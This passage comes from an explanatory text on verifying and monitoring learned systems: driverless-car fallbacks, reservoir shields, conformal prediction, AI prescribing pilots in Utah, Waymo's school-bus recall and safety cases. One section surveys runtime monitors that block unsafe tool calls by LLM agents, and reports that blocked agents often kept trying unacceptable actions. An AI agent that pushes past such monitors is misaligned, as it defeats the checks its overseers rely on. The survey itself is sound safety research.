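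However, the proof is about the true distance, while the switch receives a measured one. If the measurement is 10% too high, the obstacle is 45.5 metres away when the switch receives a reading of 50 metres, and the car hits it at 6.7 metres a second, or 24 kilometres an hour. If the distance comes from a neural network that processes camera images, the network may also miss the obstacle, in which case the fallback never acts. The guarantee then depends on a learned component again, even though the controller, the switch and the brakes all work as specified.

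Engineers can specify how much error in the distance measurement is acceptable. If the reported distance never exceeds the true distance by more than e metres, switching at a reported 50 + e metres is safe. They can also use a sensor that relies less on learning. Radar calculates distance from the travel time of radio waves, but software still has to distinguish echoes from obstacles from those from bridges or drain covers.

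Simplex also requires a safe state to fall back to. A car can usually stop, though stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Farrell and colleagues describe drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS. If a drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land. On the way it could hit the mine's walls or equipment and in the worst case start a fire, so the engineers had to build a safety case for the fallback itself.

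Shielding applies the same idea to single actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) used a temporal logic specification and a simplified model of the environment to calculate in advance which actions are safe in each state. While the system runs, the shield lets safe actions through and replaces the others.

A shield for the reservoir in the world-model example must keep the water at or below 70 million cubic metres when up to 8 million can flow in each day. All of a day's inflow may arrive before any release, so each day must start with at most 62 million. If today starts with 60 million, the AI has to release at least 6 million, because 60 + 8 − 6 = 62. The shield accepts any release of at least 6 million and raises smaller ones to 6 million. If the gates could release only 5 million a day, the worst case would add 3 million every day,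 so no starting level would be safe forever. Engineers could learn this from the calculation before putting the shield into use.

Unlike a plain monitor, a shield needs a model of the environment, which here is the limit of 8 million a day. But this model can be much simpler than one that predicts how the reservoir will behave.

### Watching the assumptions

A proof about a running system applies only while its assumptions hold, and Seshia and colleagues suggested that a car should monitor these assumptions as it drives. Some are easy to check. A satellite receiver and a rain sensor can show whether a shuttle is still in its town and in dry weather. Brakes are almost as easy to check, because a program can compare the braking it requested with the braking it got. If the brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, the car needs 60 metres instead of 50 to stop from 20 metres a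 second, so it has to slow to 18.1 metres a second to stop within 50 metres. However, the program can detect weak brakes only when the car brakes.

The assumption that the network reports every person in time is much harder to monitor, because the monitor would have to detect everyone in the street. A monitor can compare the camera with a second sensor and raise an alarm when they disagree, but this fails when both miss the same person, just as two versions of a program can fail together.

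The car can also check whether the network missed something earlier. If a person who had been standing in plain view first appears in the network's output at 15 metres, the network should have reported them at 50 metres. The car can record this as a broken assumption. The record comes too late to help in this encounter, but it is useful for later ones and lets engineers count near misses without waiting for someone to be hurt.

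### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to detect inputs unlike the training data, since a network is less reliable on these. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score uses the network's confidence. For example, if an image classifier gives its best guess a probability of only 40%, the image may be unfamiliar.

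In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) measured how well this works. They trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then mixed in images from a different collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the simple score also accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones. Their method, which slightly alters each image and rescales the network's outputs, reduced this to 4.3%.

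Even the better figures would mean frequent false alarms in a car. If the camera delivers ten images a second and the detector rejects 5% of familiar ones, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then out of 100,000 images the detector correctly flags about 96 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this delays the reaction, and the car travels 20 metres every second.

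Error rates also depend on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports results as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing achieves 50%. For two similar collections of photographs, starting from a large network trained on millions of other images raised the best result from 85% to 96%. For DNA from types of bacteria missing from the training data, the best result rose from 66% to only 77%.

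These rates come from unfamiliar inputs that researchers chose, and nobody can measure a detector's error rate on kinds of input that nobody has collected. A network can also be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. For example, it may recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume but miss one in an ordinary coat. When a recession makes borrowers less likely to repay, a lender's new applications may look exactly like the old ones, in which case a detector that examines only the applications will not raise an alarm.

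### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, adds a margin of error to each prediction and guarantees how often the true value will fall within that margin. It works with any model because it uses only the model's past errors.

Suppose engineers compare the distances a network reports with laser measurements in n = 99 test situations. For each one they record by how much the network overestimated the distance. They choose an acceptable miss rate α, here 10%, sort the overestimates and take number

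(n + 1)(1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90

counting from the smallest. If this overestimate is 3 metres, the method subtracts 3 metres from every new reading. The guarantee is

P(true distance ≥ reported distance − 3 m) ≥ 1 − α = 90%

The guarantee requires the 99 test situations and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that they are equally likely to have occurred in any order. The new overestimate is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument does not depend on how the network works or how accurate it is, but an inaccurate network gets a wide margin.

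In the braking example, the switch would now act at a reading of 53 metres. But a 10% miss rate is far too high for a safety system, and achieving a lower rate takes more data. For a miss rate of one in a million, the engineers would need at least 999,999 test situations, which is similar in scale to what the 3/n rule requires for testing.

The 90% is also an average. If nine trips in ten take place in daylight, coverage of 95% by day and 45% by night satisfies the guarantee, because 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. High coverage by day does little to protect a pedestrian at night. Engineers can calculate separate margins for day and night, but they need enough data for each and must know in advance which distinctions matter.

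In use, exchangeability often fails. Fog lasts for hours, so its errors come together, and a new city may have darker streets than the test situations. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the margin after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, and αₜ is the setting used to choose the margin at step t. The term errₜ is 1 if the truth fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast the setting changes. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.009, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the setting stays level when one prediction in ten misses.

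This rule comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data at all. If the setting starts at 0.1, the share of misses over T steps differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ) / (γT)

This is 0.9 percentage points after 10,000 steps but 91 points after 100, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful for the first hundred predictions. The misses may also cluster, so a car could use up its whole allowance of misses in the first minutes of fog, when the margins are still too narrow. During long periods with many misses, the rule may set an infinite margin, which is always correct but gives the car no information about distance.

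The rule also requires finding out soon after each prediction whether it was right. A car may get a better measurement as it approaches an obstacle, but a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

### Agents that act through tools

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a customer database or a payment system. Nobody can list an agent's plans before release, but each tool call is an event that a monitor can read. Many rules about these calls are easy to state, such as the rule that an agent must confirm a customer's identity before it opens their account.

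*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. It identifies runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce those rules. One tool in the review, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and checking each rule took milliseconds. Another, ProbGuard, uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely a violation is. It reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in simulated household tasks, and agents still completed 80% of the tasks. In driving scenarios, it predicted violations up to 16 seconds ahead without false alarms.

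A monitor that checks each action before it happens cannot account for actions the agent has not yet generated, so it may approve the first steps of a plan that has no safe ending. Dantas and colleagues therefore judge enforcement by the safe success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without breaking any rule.

One study used τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks with written policies, to test a system that blocks agents' unsafe actions. The system blocked up to 94% of them, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, agents often kept making unacceptable attempts until the task was stuck.

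This result comes from a single study of two fairly small open-weight models that reported no confidence intervals, and the review rates its certainty as "Very Low". Models of this size may fail many such tasks even when nothing is blocked, so the 5% does not measure the effect of blocking alone. Dantas and colleagues also cite a separate benchmark in which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety rule. That benchmark did not involve blocking, but it too shows that an agent can achieve either success or safety without the other.

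Dantas and colleagues suggest an explanation that no study in the review tested. Training examples may contain few cases in which something refuses an agent's action, so when the monitor blocks an action, the agent faces an unfamiliar situation and makes more mistakes. The monitor would then be causing a distribution shift.

The results were better when the monitor offered a safe way to continue. Agent-C, another tool in the review, has the model generate a permitted tool call in place of a forbidden one. With OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the agent's task performance score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The car's fallback and the reservoir's shield also replace a dangerous action with a safe one. For a customer service agent, the safe action might be to hand the conversation to a person.

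All of these tools also need correct rules, because a monitor enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. On a benchmark for translating English task descriptions into a formal planning language, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%. A model trained for the task reached 34.2%, and newer models may do better.

### Staged release and incident reports

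Monitors check properties that somebody has written down. Developers can release the system in stages, starting with a few users under close supervision, to find out whether it helps its users. This is a form of validation because it tests the actual product with actual users. The early stages also limit how many people a mistake can harm.

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne to adults. The system chooses from approved treatments on the basis of photographs and a questionnaire, and does not cover severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

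1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

The company's description differs in some details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as promising two physicians in the first stage, reviews at least weekly in the second, and a monthly sample of 10% in the third.

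If the first 100 cases contain no errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, with 95% confidence. For 500 cases without errors, the bound is about 0.6%. The order of the stages makes sense given these bounds. An error rate just under 3% would be compatible with a first stage without errors, and it would produce about 15 wrong prescriptions among the next 500 patients, which may be an acceptable risk for acne creams.

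But the pilot allows some disagreement with physicians. According to ABC News, the conditions for moving on include 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A system with five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the agreement condition, even though its true disagreement rate could be about 10%. Legion, another company in Utah's programme, must meet stricter limits for renewing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement in Legion's first 250 cases, which physicians review in advance, and more than 99% in the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

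These reviews would miss several kinds of harm:

- **Rare harms.** If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 will be affected.
- **Delayed harms.** A reviewer who sees a prescription the next day cannot know that the patient's skin will react a month later.
- **Errors that the reviewer shares.** If a photograph does not show that a rash is something other than acne, the physician who reviews it may make the same mistake as the software. Agreement would then be 100%.
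- **Harms outside the record.** Someone who uses the app instead of visiting a dermatologist may miss an examination that would have found a skin cancer.
- **Harms that no single case shows.** If the system recommended antibiotic creams more often than dermatologists do, each prescription might be reasonable while resistant bacteria became more common.

Reviewing a sample also leaves most errors in place. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 1% are wrong, a 10% sample contains one of the ten errors on average, and has roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none. Utah's policymakers appear to distinguish between reviewing a prescription before and after it is issued. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that under a draft state law from November, neither sampling nor checks made after the output reaches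 the patient would count as "meaningful review".

Incident reports can reveal some of the harms that reviews miss, because patients and pharmacists notice things that are not in the file. ABC News reports that a physician will review every case with a side effect and that patients can message a physician through the app. The Utah Office of AI Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company responsible for monitoring known and potential risks, and states that the agreement is not an endorsement of the technology.

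An older pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows the limits of incident reports. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Physicians still had to authorise every request, so the record reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physicians. Harm can also go unreported. If patients report only one harm in ten, 500 patients without a report support an upper bound of 6% on the rate of harm, compared with 0.6% if they report every harm.

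The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measurements for later phases, once there was more evidence of safety. It did have anecdotes about help in several languages and at all hours. Agreement between the software and physicians cannot show whether patients with easier renewals stay healthier, which is a question of validation.

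## What happens to the evidence when the system changes?

A proof or a test result applies to one version of a system in one setting. Suppose physicians in a staged pilot review a model's prescriptions for 300 patients, and the company then retrains the model. Those reviews are evidence about the new model only if it behaves much like the old one.

### Three kinds of change

A system can change after release through scheduled retraining or learning in use. The environment can also change while the system stays the same, for example when a hospital buys new scanners. Since nobody releases a new version in that case, engineers may not realise they need to repeat their tests.

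van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA report, explain why retraining and learning in use need different methods. A system that learns "offline", during development, no longer changes once training ends, so engineers can apply ordinary verification methods to it. Engineers did this for a neural network that was meant to replace large lookup tables in aircraft fuel gauges. A system that learns "online", after release, invalidates earlier verification whenever it changes. The report concludes that engineers have to verify such systems at runtime.

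Some systems are easier to check while they run than others. A monitor can compare each action of a controller with a rule, whether the controller learned the action or a programmer specified it. A classifier is much harder to check, because the right answer is usually not available at that point.

Evidence about a frozen system can go out of date too, since, according to van Wesel and Goodloe, some distribution shift always occurs.

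### The cost of starting again

The safest policy would be to discard all evidence after every update. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars drives 10 million miles between updates without a fatal crash. By the 3/n rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below

3 / 10,000,000 = 30 per 100 million miles

In October 2025 NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety, estimated that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would take more than two and a half years, and Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for all of that time.

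More frequent events are easier to measure. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, one version would have about seven in 10 million miles. Seven crashes give an upper bound of about 1.3 per million, well below the human rate of 3.77. A company can therefore show within weeks that a new version causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not that it causes fewer deaths.

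### When old evidence still counts

To use miles from earlier versions, someone has to assume that the new version is not much worse. The assumption can be written as an inequality. If the new version fails, then either the old version would have failed too or the two versions acted differently, so

p_new ≤ p_old + d

where d is the probability that they act differently. Engineers can estimate d by running both versions on recorded inputs. For a car, this works only up to the first different action, because the recording does not contain what would have happened next. The bound is also pessimistic, since most differences are harmless. But to bound the death rate in this way, engineers would have to show that the versions differ less than about once in 100 million miles, and hardly any useful update would meet that condition.

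Adding up the miles driven by all versions of a system can hide a bad version. Suppose ten versions each drive 20 million miles. Nine have a rate of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and the latest has a rate of 5. The combined rate is 0.95, slightly better than that of human drivers, but the version now on the road is almost five times as dangerous as they are. The safety engineer Phil Koopman objects to Waymo's safety claims on these grounds in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

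Proofs sometimes carry over completely. In the fallback-brake example, the proof still holds after engineers retrain the learned controller, as long as the speed limiter works. A proof also holds after the environment changes if the new environment lies within E. The thermostat's proof covers any room that cools by up to two degrees a minute with the heater off, so it still applies if better insulation halves the cooling rate.

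When the operating conditions are narrowed, a proof that covered every situation in the original conditions still holds, but a failure rate measured in tests may rise because it is an average. For example, if a company restricts a car to half of its former trips, and all the failures happened on that half, the failure rate doubles.

### Rechecking only what changed

Engineers can also repeat the verification but reuse parts of the earlier work. The small network discussed earlier,

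f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

never outputs more than 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. The proof split the problem into two cases, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂. Suppose retraining changes the network to

f′ = 1.02 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

and the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.1. A verifier can reuse the old proof in two ways:

1. It keeps the two cases and recalculates the bound in each. The results are 1.02 and 1, so the property holds. The tool does not have to work out again which splits it needs.
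2. It bounds the difference between the networks. Here f′ − f is never more than 0.02, so f′ is at most 1 + 0.02.

Neither method assumes that the new network is safe. If the requirement were that the output never exceeds 1, both would correctly fail to prove it, because f′ outputs 1.02 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

Reuse helps most when the first proof took a lot of computation and the network changed little. If developers train a new network from scratch, its units may not correspond to the old ones, which would make the old splits useless. For a small network such as ACAS Xu, where current tools settle every case within two minutes, engineers can run the whole verification again.

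When engineers have no proof to reuse, they rely on regression tests. They keep a collection of situations that earlier versions handled correctly, add a new one whenever they fix a fault, and test every new version on the collection before release. A failure shows that an update broke something that used to work. As with a search that finds no failures, a pass does not support a 3/n bound on the failure rate.

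### Systems that keep learning

One way to verify a system that learns in use is to limit how far its parameters may change, then verify every permitted version at once by treating the parameters as extra inputs. In the small network, suppose learning may set the weight of each unit anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05. Checking the same two cases then shows that the output is at most 1.05 for every network that learning can reach. But a network with 13,000 parameters would add 13,000 uncertain quantities, so the bounds quickly become too loose unless the permitted range is tiny.

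Another option is to limit the policy. Suppose that in any state the updated policy may depart from the verified one with a probability of at most ε. The probability that it departs at least once in n steps is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 1,000 and n is 100, this is 9.5%. If the verified policy fails in 0.1% of such runs, we can guarantee only that the updated policy fails in at most 9.6% of them.

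Engineers have to measure both limits from the verified version. If they measured from the previous update, 50 changes of 0.01 could move a weight from 1 to 1.5. Strict limits also reduce what the system can learn. Van Wesel and Goodloe warn that restricting how a system explores new actions could severely harm its performance.

Their main example is a car's automatic gearbox whose controller keeps learning when to change gear. One requirement is that it never shifts down from first gear. If the controller stores its policy as a table, each update changes the action for only a few states, and a monitor needs to check only those. If the initial table and every change to it are acceptable, the table remains acceptable after any number of changes. The proof about the printer used the same reasoning, since every step preserved the invariant. If a neural network stores the policy, one update can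 change the action in any state, so checking only a few states is no longer enough. The monitor can still block each forbidden action as it comes up.

The engine must also stay below 6,000 revolutions per minute. To check this before a gear change, a monitor must predict the effect of the change. van Wesel and Goodloe suggest learning a model of the car during training and using it to check a probabilistic requirement, such as a probability of at most one in 100,000 that the engine exceeds the limit. The result then depends on the training conditions resembling the roads where people drive the car.

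Radu Calinescu and colleagues developed a way to keep such a model up to date, known as runtime quantitative verification. It has four steps:

1. Before release, engineers model the system as a set of states with a probability for each transition. They leave the probabilities that may change as unknowns.
2. While the system runs, a monitor estimates the unknowns from what happens.
3. A probabilistic model checker recalculates the probability that the system violates its requirement.
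4. If this is too high, the system switches to another configuration that passes the check.

Suppose a driverless shuttle needs radio clearance before it crosses a road. It tries three times, and if every attempt fails, it stops and blocks the track. This is allowed at no more than 0.1% of crossings. If each attempt fails with probability q, independently of the others, all three fail with probability q³. Before release, q was 5%, which gives a blockage at about 0.01% of crossings. Then someone puts up a building beside the track, and 12 of the next 100 attempts fail. With q at 12%, the blockage rate is 0.17%, which is too high. Allowing a fourth attempt lowers it to 0.02%.

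This calculation depends on the estimate of q. Twelve failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 6.4% and 20%, so the probability that all three attempts fail could be from 0.03% to 0.8%. Collecting more observations would narrow the range but delay the shuttle's reaction. Updating q also leaves the model's structure unchanged, including its assumption that attempts are independent. If the building obstructs the signal for minutes at a time, that assumption is false, and a fourth attempt helps much less than the formula suggests.

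### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States traditionally had to make a new submission to the FDA for each significant change. The FDA now lets them submit a "predetermined change control plan" together with the original device. It finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August. A plan has three parts:

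- a description of the changes that the maker intends to make;
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria that the maker sets in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release the changes it covers without a new submission. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still requires one. The FDA reviews a range of future versions before they exist, much as a verifier can cover a range of parameters with one proof. However, the FDA approves a test procedure rather than a proof, so safety depends on how demanding that procedure is.

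*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under such a plan. IMVARIA's Fibresolve software analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If lung capacity is missing, the software falls back on version 1.

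The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one in either sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) or specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% |
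| Specificity (217 other patients) | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 easily met the condition. Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison precise. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the figures in the table imply that version 2 was correct on eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that the update did no great harm, but weak evidence that it helped.

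A margin of 10 points is also generous when the old version detects only 41% of cases. If a maker compared each update only with the previous version, several small losses could add up. Fibresolve's plan limits this by also requiring every version to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. If the company tests many future versions on the same 300 patients, one may pass by luck. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test cannot show whether today's scanners or patients differ. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

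Few makers had such plans at first. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) included one. Most of these authorisations came before the final guidance, so the share may have risen since. The figure does not measure how many updates were made or whether patients benefited.

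The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

An update can also break something that used to work, and fixing the fault does not always fix the behaviour. Texas, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children and stay stopped while its signals are on. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta.

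Waymo explained the cause to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before, so testing it and the new prediction method separately might not have revealed the fault. A regression test of the whole system that required the car to wait until the bus retracted its stop arm could have caught it, if the simulated bus triggered the wrong prediction.

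Waymo found the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring. After what it called successful validation, it updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and it filed a recall on 10 December. It reported 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported that the Austin school district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026. The US accident investigator NTSB examined one from 12 January and published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other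 vehicles also passed the bus.

In this case the car did wait, so the failure was different from the one Waymo described in the recall. The update may have fixed the original fault without meeting the requirement, because the system that must meet it includes the remote worker as well as the software. Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation was incomplete from the start, since in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or even slow down.

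On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 cars are under review.

A majority of the incidents came after the update, which shows that it did not eliminate the behaviour, but not whether it made it rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and about 50 weeks passed between the update and the query. If the weekly rate had stayed the same, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the update. If just over half did, the rate fell by about 80%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the regulator's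 summary marks the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. Weekly rates are also hard to compare because the fleet has grown and few school buses run in summer.

Citations provide some further evidence. The 12 that Waymo reported fell within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, less than two weeks without a citation would be enough to show some improvement, and about 18 school weeks would show a 90% reduction. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo said in November 2026 it had received no school-bus citations since March, a period of roughly 20 school weeks excluding the summer holidays. If the statement is complete and the cars still meet as many buses with cameras, the behaviour has become much rarer. But this improvement came months after the earlier November update,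 so later changes may have caused it.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses. Koopman wanted the company to exclude stopped school buses from its operating conditions until it had fixed the problem. Waymo declined to stop operating, according to the district's police chief, whom Koopman quotes. Waymo was more cautious in a 2026 recall, after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April, while still developing a permanent fix.

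## How are proof, tests and monitoring combined?

The makers of a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians may have a proof about its fallback controller, test results for its camera network and a monitor that checks the weather. Each supports only part of the claim that the car is safe enough to sell, so engineers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Safety cases are common for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

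### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the car stops for people in its path". Evidence is a fact that others can check, such as a test record or a machine-checked proof. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by splitting the claim into smaller ones. A good safety case also lists its assumptions, which are statements it relies on without giving evidence.

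For a conventional aircraft control system, engineers can split the main claim of the safety case into claims about components, and the case then stays largely valid until the next design change. Lee and colleagues give three reasons why this works less well for modern AI systems. First, developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Second, there is often no agreed right answer to test against, so developers have to argue that the model is no worse than the person or program it replaces, which may never have been certified either. Third, a company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control updates to that model, so its safety case can go out of date even if the company changes nothing.

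The braking car largely avoids these problems, because it has one task and its makers control its software.

### A small safety case for the braking car

Suppose the makers want to claim that the car stops in time for at least 99.8% of people standing in its path. At 50 kilometres an hour, it must start reacting by the time it is about 23 metres away. The table splits the claim into three smaller ones, with invented but plausible evidence for each.

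| Smaller claim | Evidence | Chance that it is false in one encounter |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector reports the person by 23 metres, the fallback controller stops the car in time | A proof about the controller, and the supplier's figure for how often the brakes are too weak | at most 0.001% |
| The detector reports the person by 23 metres | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss | at most 0.1% |
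| The car is within its operating conditions | Bad weather on 1% of trips, and a monitor that detected it in all of 300 trials | at most 0.01% |

The second and third rows both follow from the 3/n rule. For the third, 300 trials without a miss give an upper bound of 1% on the monitor's miss rate, and 1% of 1% is 0.01%.

The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if they tend to go wrong together. The car therefore fails to stop in at most 0.111% of encounters, which supports the claim of 99.8%. The two test results each have 95% confidence, so by the same reasoning both bounds hold with at least 90% confidence.

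The detector accounts for about 90% of the total. Perfect brakes would lower the total only from 0.111% to 0.110%, while ten times as many clean detector tests would lower it to 0.021%.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the staged encounters resemble real ones, which the table does not list. Suppose that 2% of real pedestrians are unlike any of the test dummies, perhaps because they are crouching or carrying a mattress, and the detector misses half of them. The car then hits 1% of people in its path, about nine times the calculated limit, even though every number in the table is correct.

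### Contracts between the parts

The first claim in the table is conditional because the controller stops the car only if the detector reports the person. Engineers can write such a claim as an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (A, G) in which a component guarantees G whenever its assumption A holds. Here are possible contracts for the car.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Approved weather | The reported distance is accurate to within 1 metre |
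| Controller | The reported distance is accurate to within 1 metre | It commands full braking in time |
| Brakes | Full braking command, dry road | The car slows by at least 7 metres per second squared |

The detector's guarantee is the controller's assumption, and the controller's guarantee supplies part of the brakes' assumption. If all three contracts hold, the car stops in time on a dry road in approved weather. If one contract holds with a probability of at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold with a probability of at least

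p₁ + p₂ − 1

For example, 99.9% and 99% give 98.9%. This is the same calculation as adding up the chances of failure.

Contracts also limit the work an update causes. After retraining the detector, engineers have to test its contract again, but the proof about the controller remains valid. However, a contract guarantees nothing when its assumption is false. A detector that works only in sunshine can satisfy a contract that assumes sunshine, so someone still has to check whether that assumption holds.

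### Proof in some conditions, tests in the rest

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, November 2025) describes a tool that combines contracts automatically. The tool accepts three kinds of evidence: simulated tests of scenarios written in the Scenic language, proofs checked by Lean, and outside assumptions with a stated probability and confidence. It calculates a bound for the whole system and produces a safety case that records which evidence supports each claim.

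In the first case study, a car must keep its distance from the car in front, which it measures with a radar, a laser and a camera. The sensors' makers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The controller uses the median of the three readings.

The median, or middle value, of three readings always lies within the range between any two of them. If the radar and laser readings are both within a given distance of the true value, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. This argument covers 35% of the situations in the study, so the tool could spend all its testing time on the other 65%.

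After eight hours of simulation, the tool showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the system without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55% in the same time, a figure the combined method passed within 15 minutes. But 94.59% allows a failure in about one case in 18. The study also assumed, as if outside tests had shown it, that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99%, so more simulation could not have raised the guaranteed figure above 99%.

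In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. Sensor guarantees and proofs cover 53% of the situations. After eight hours, the combined method gave a lower bound of 99.81% on the probability of passing, compared with 99.61% for testing alone, both with 99.9% confidence. The tool counts situations in the proved part as passes without simulating them, so each simulated flight counts for about two (1/0.47 ≈ 2.1). This halves the upper bound on failures, from 0.39% to 0.19%. A tenfold reduction by the same means would require the guarantees to cover about 90% of situations.

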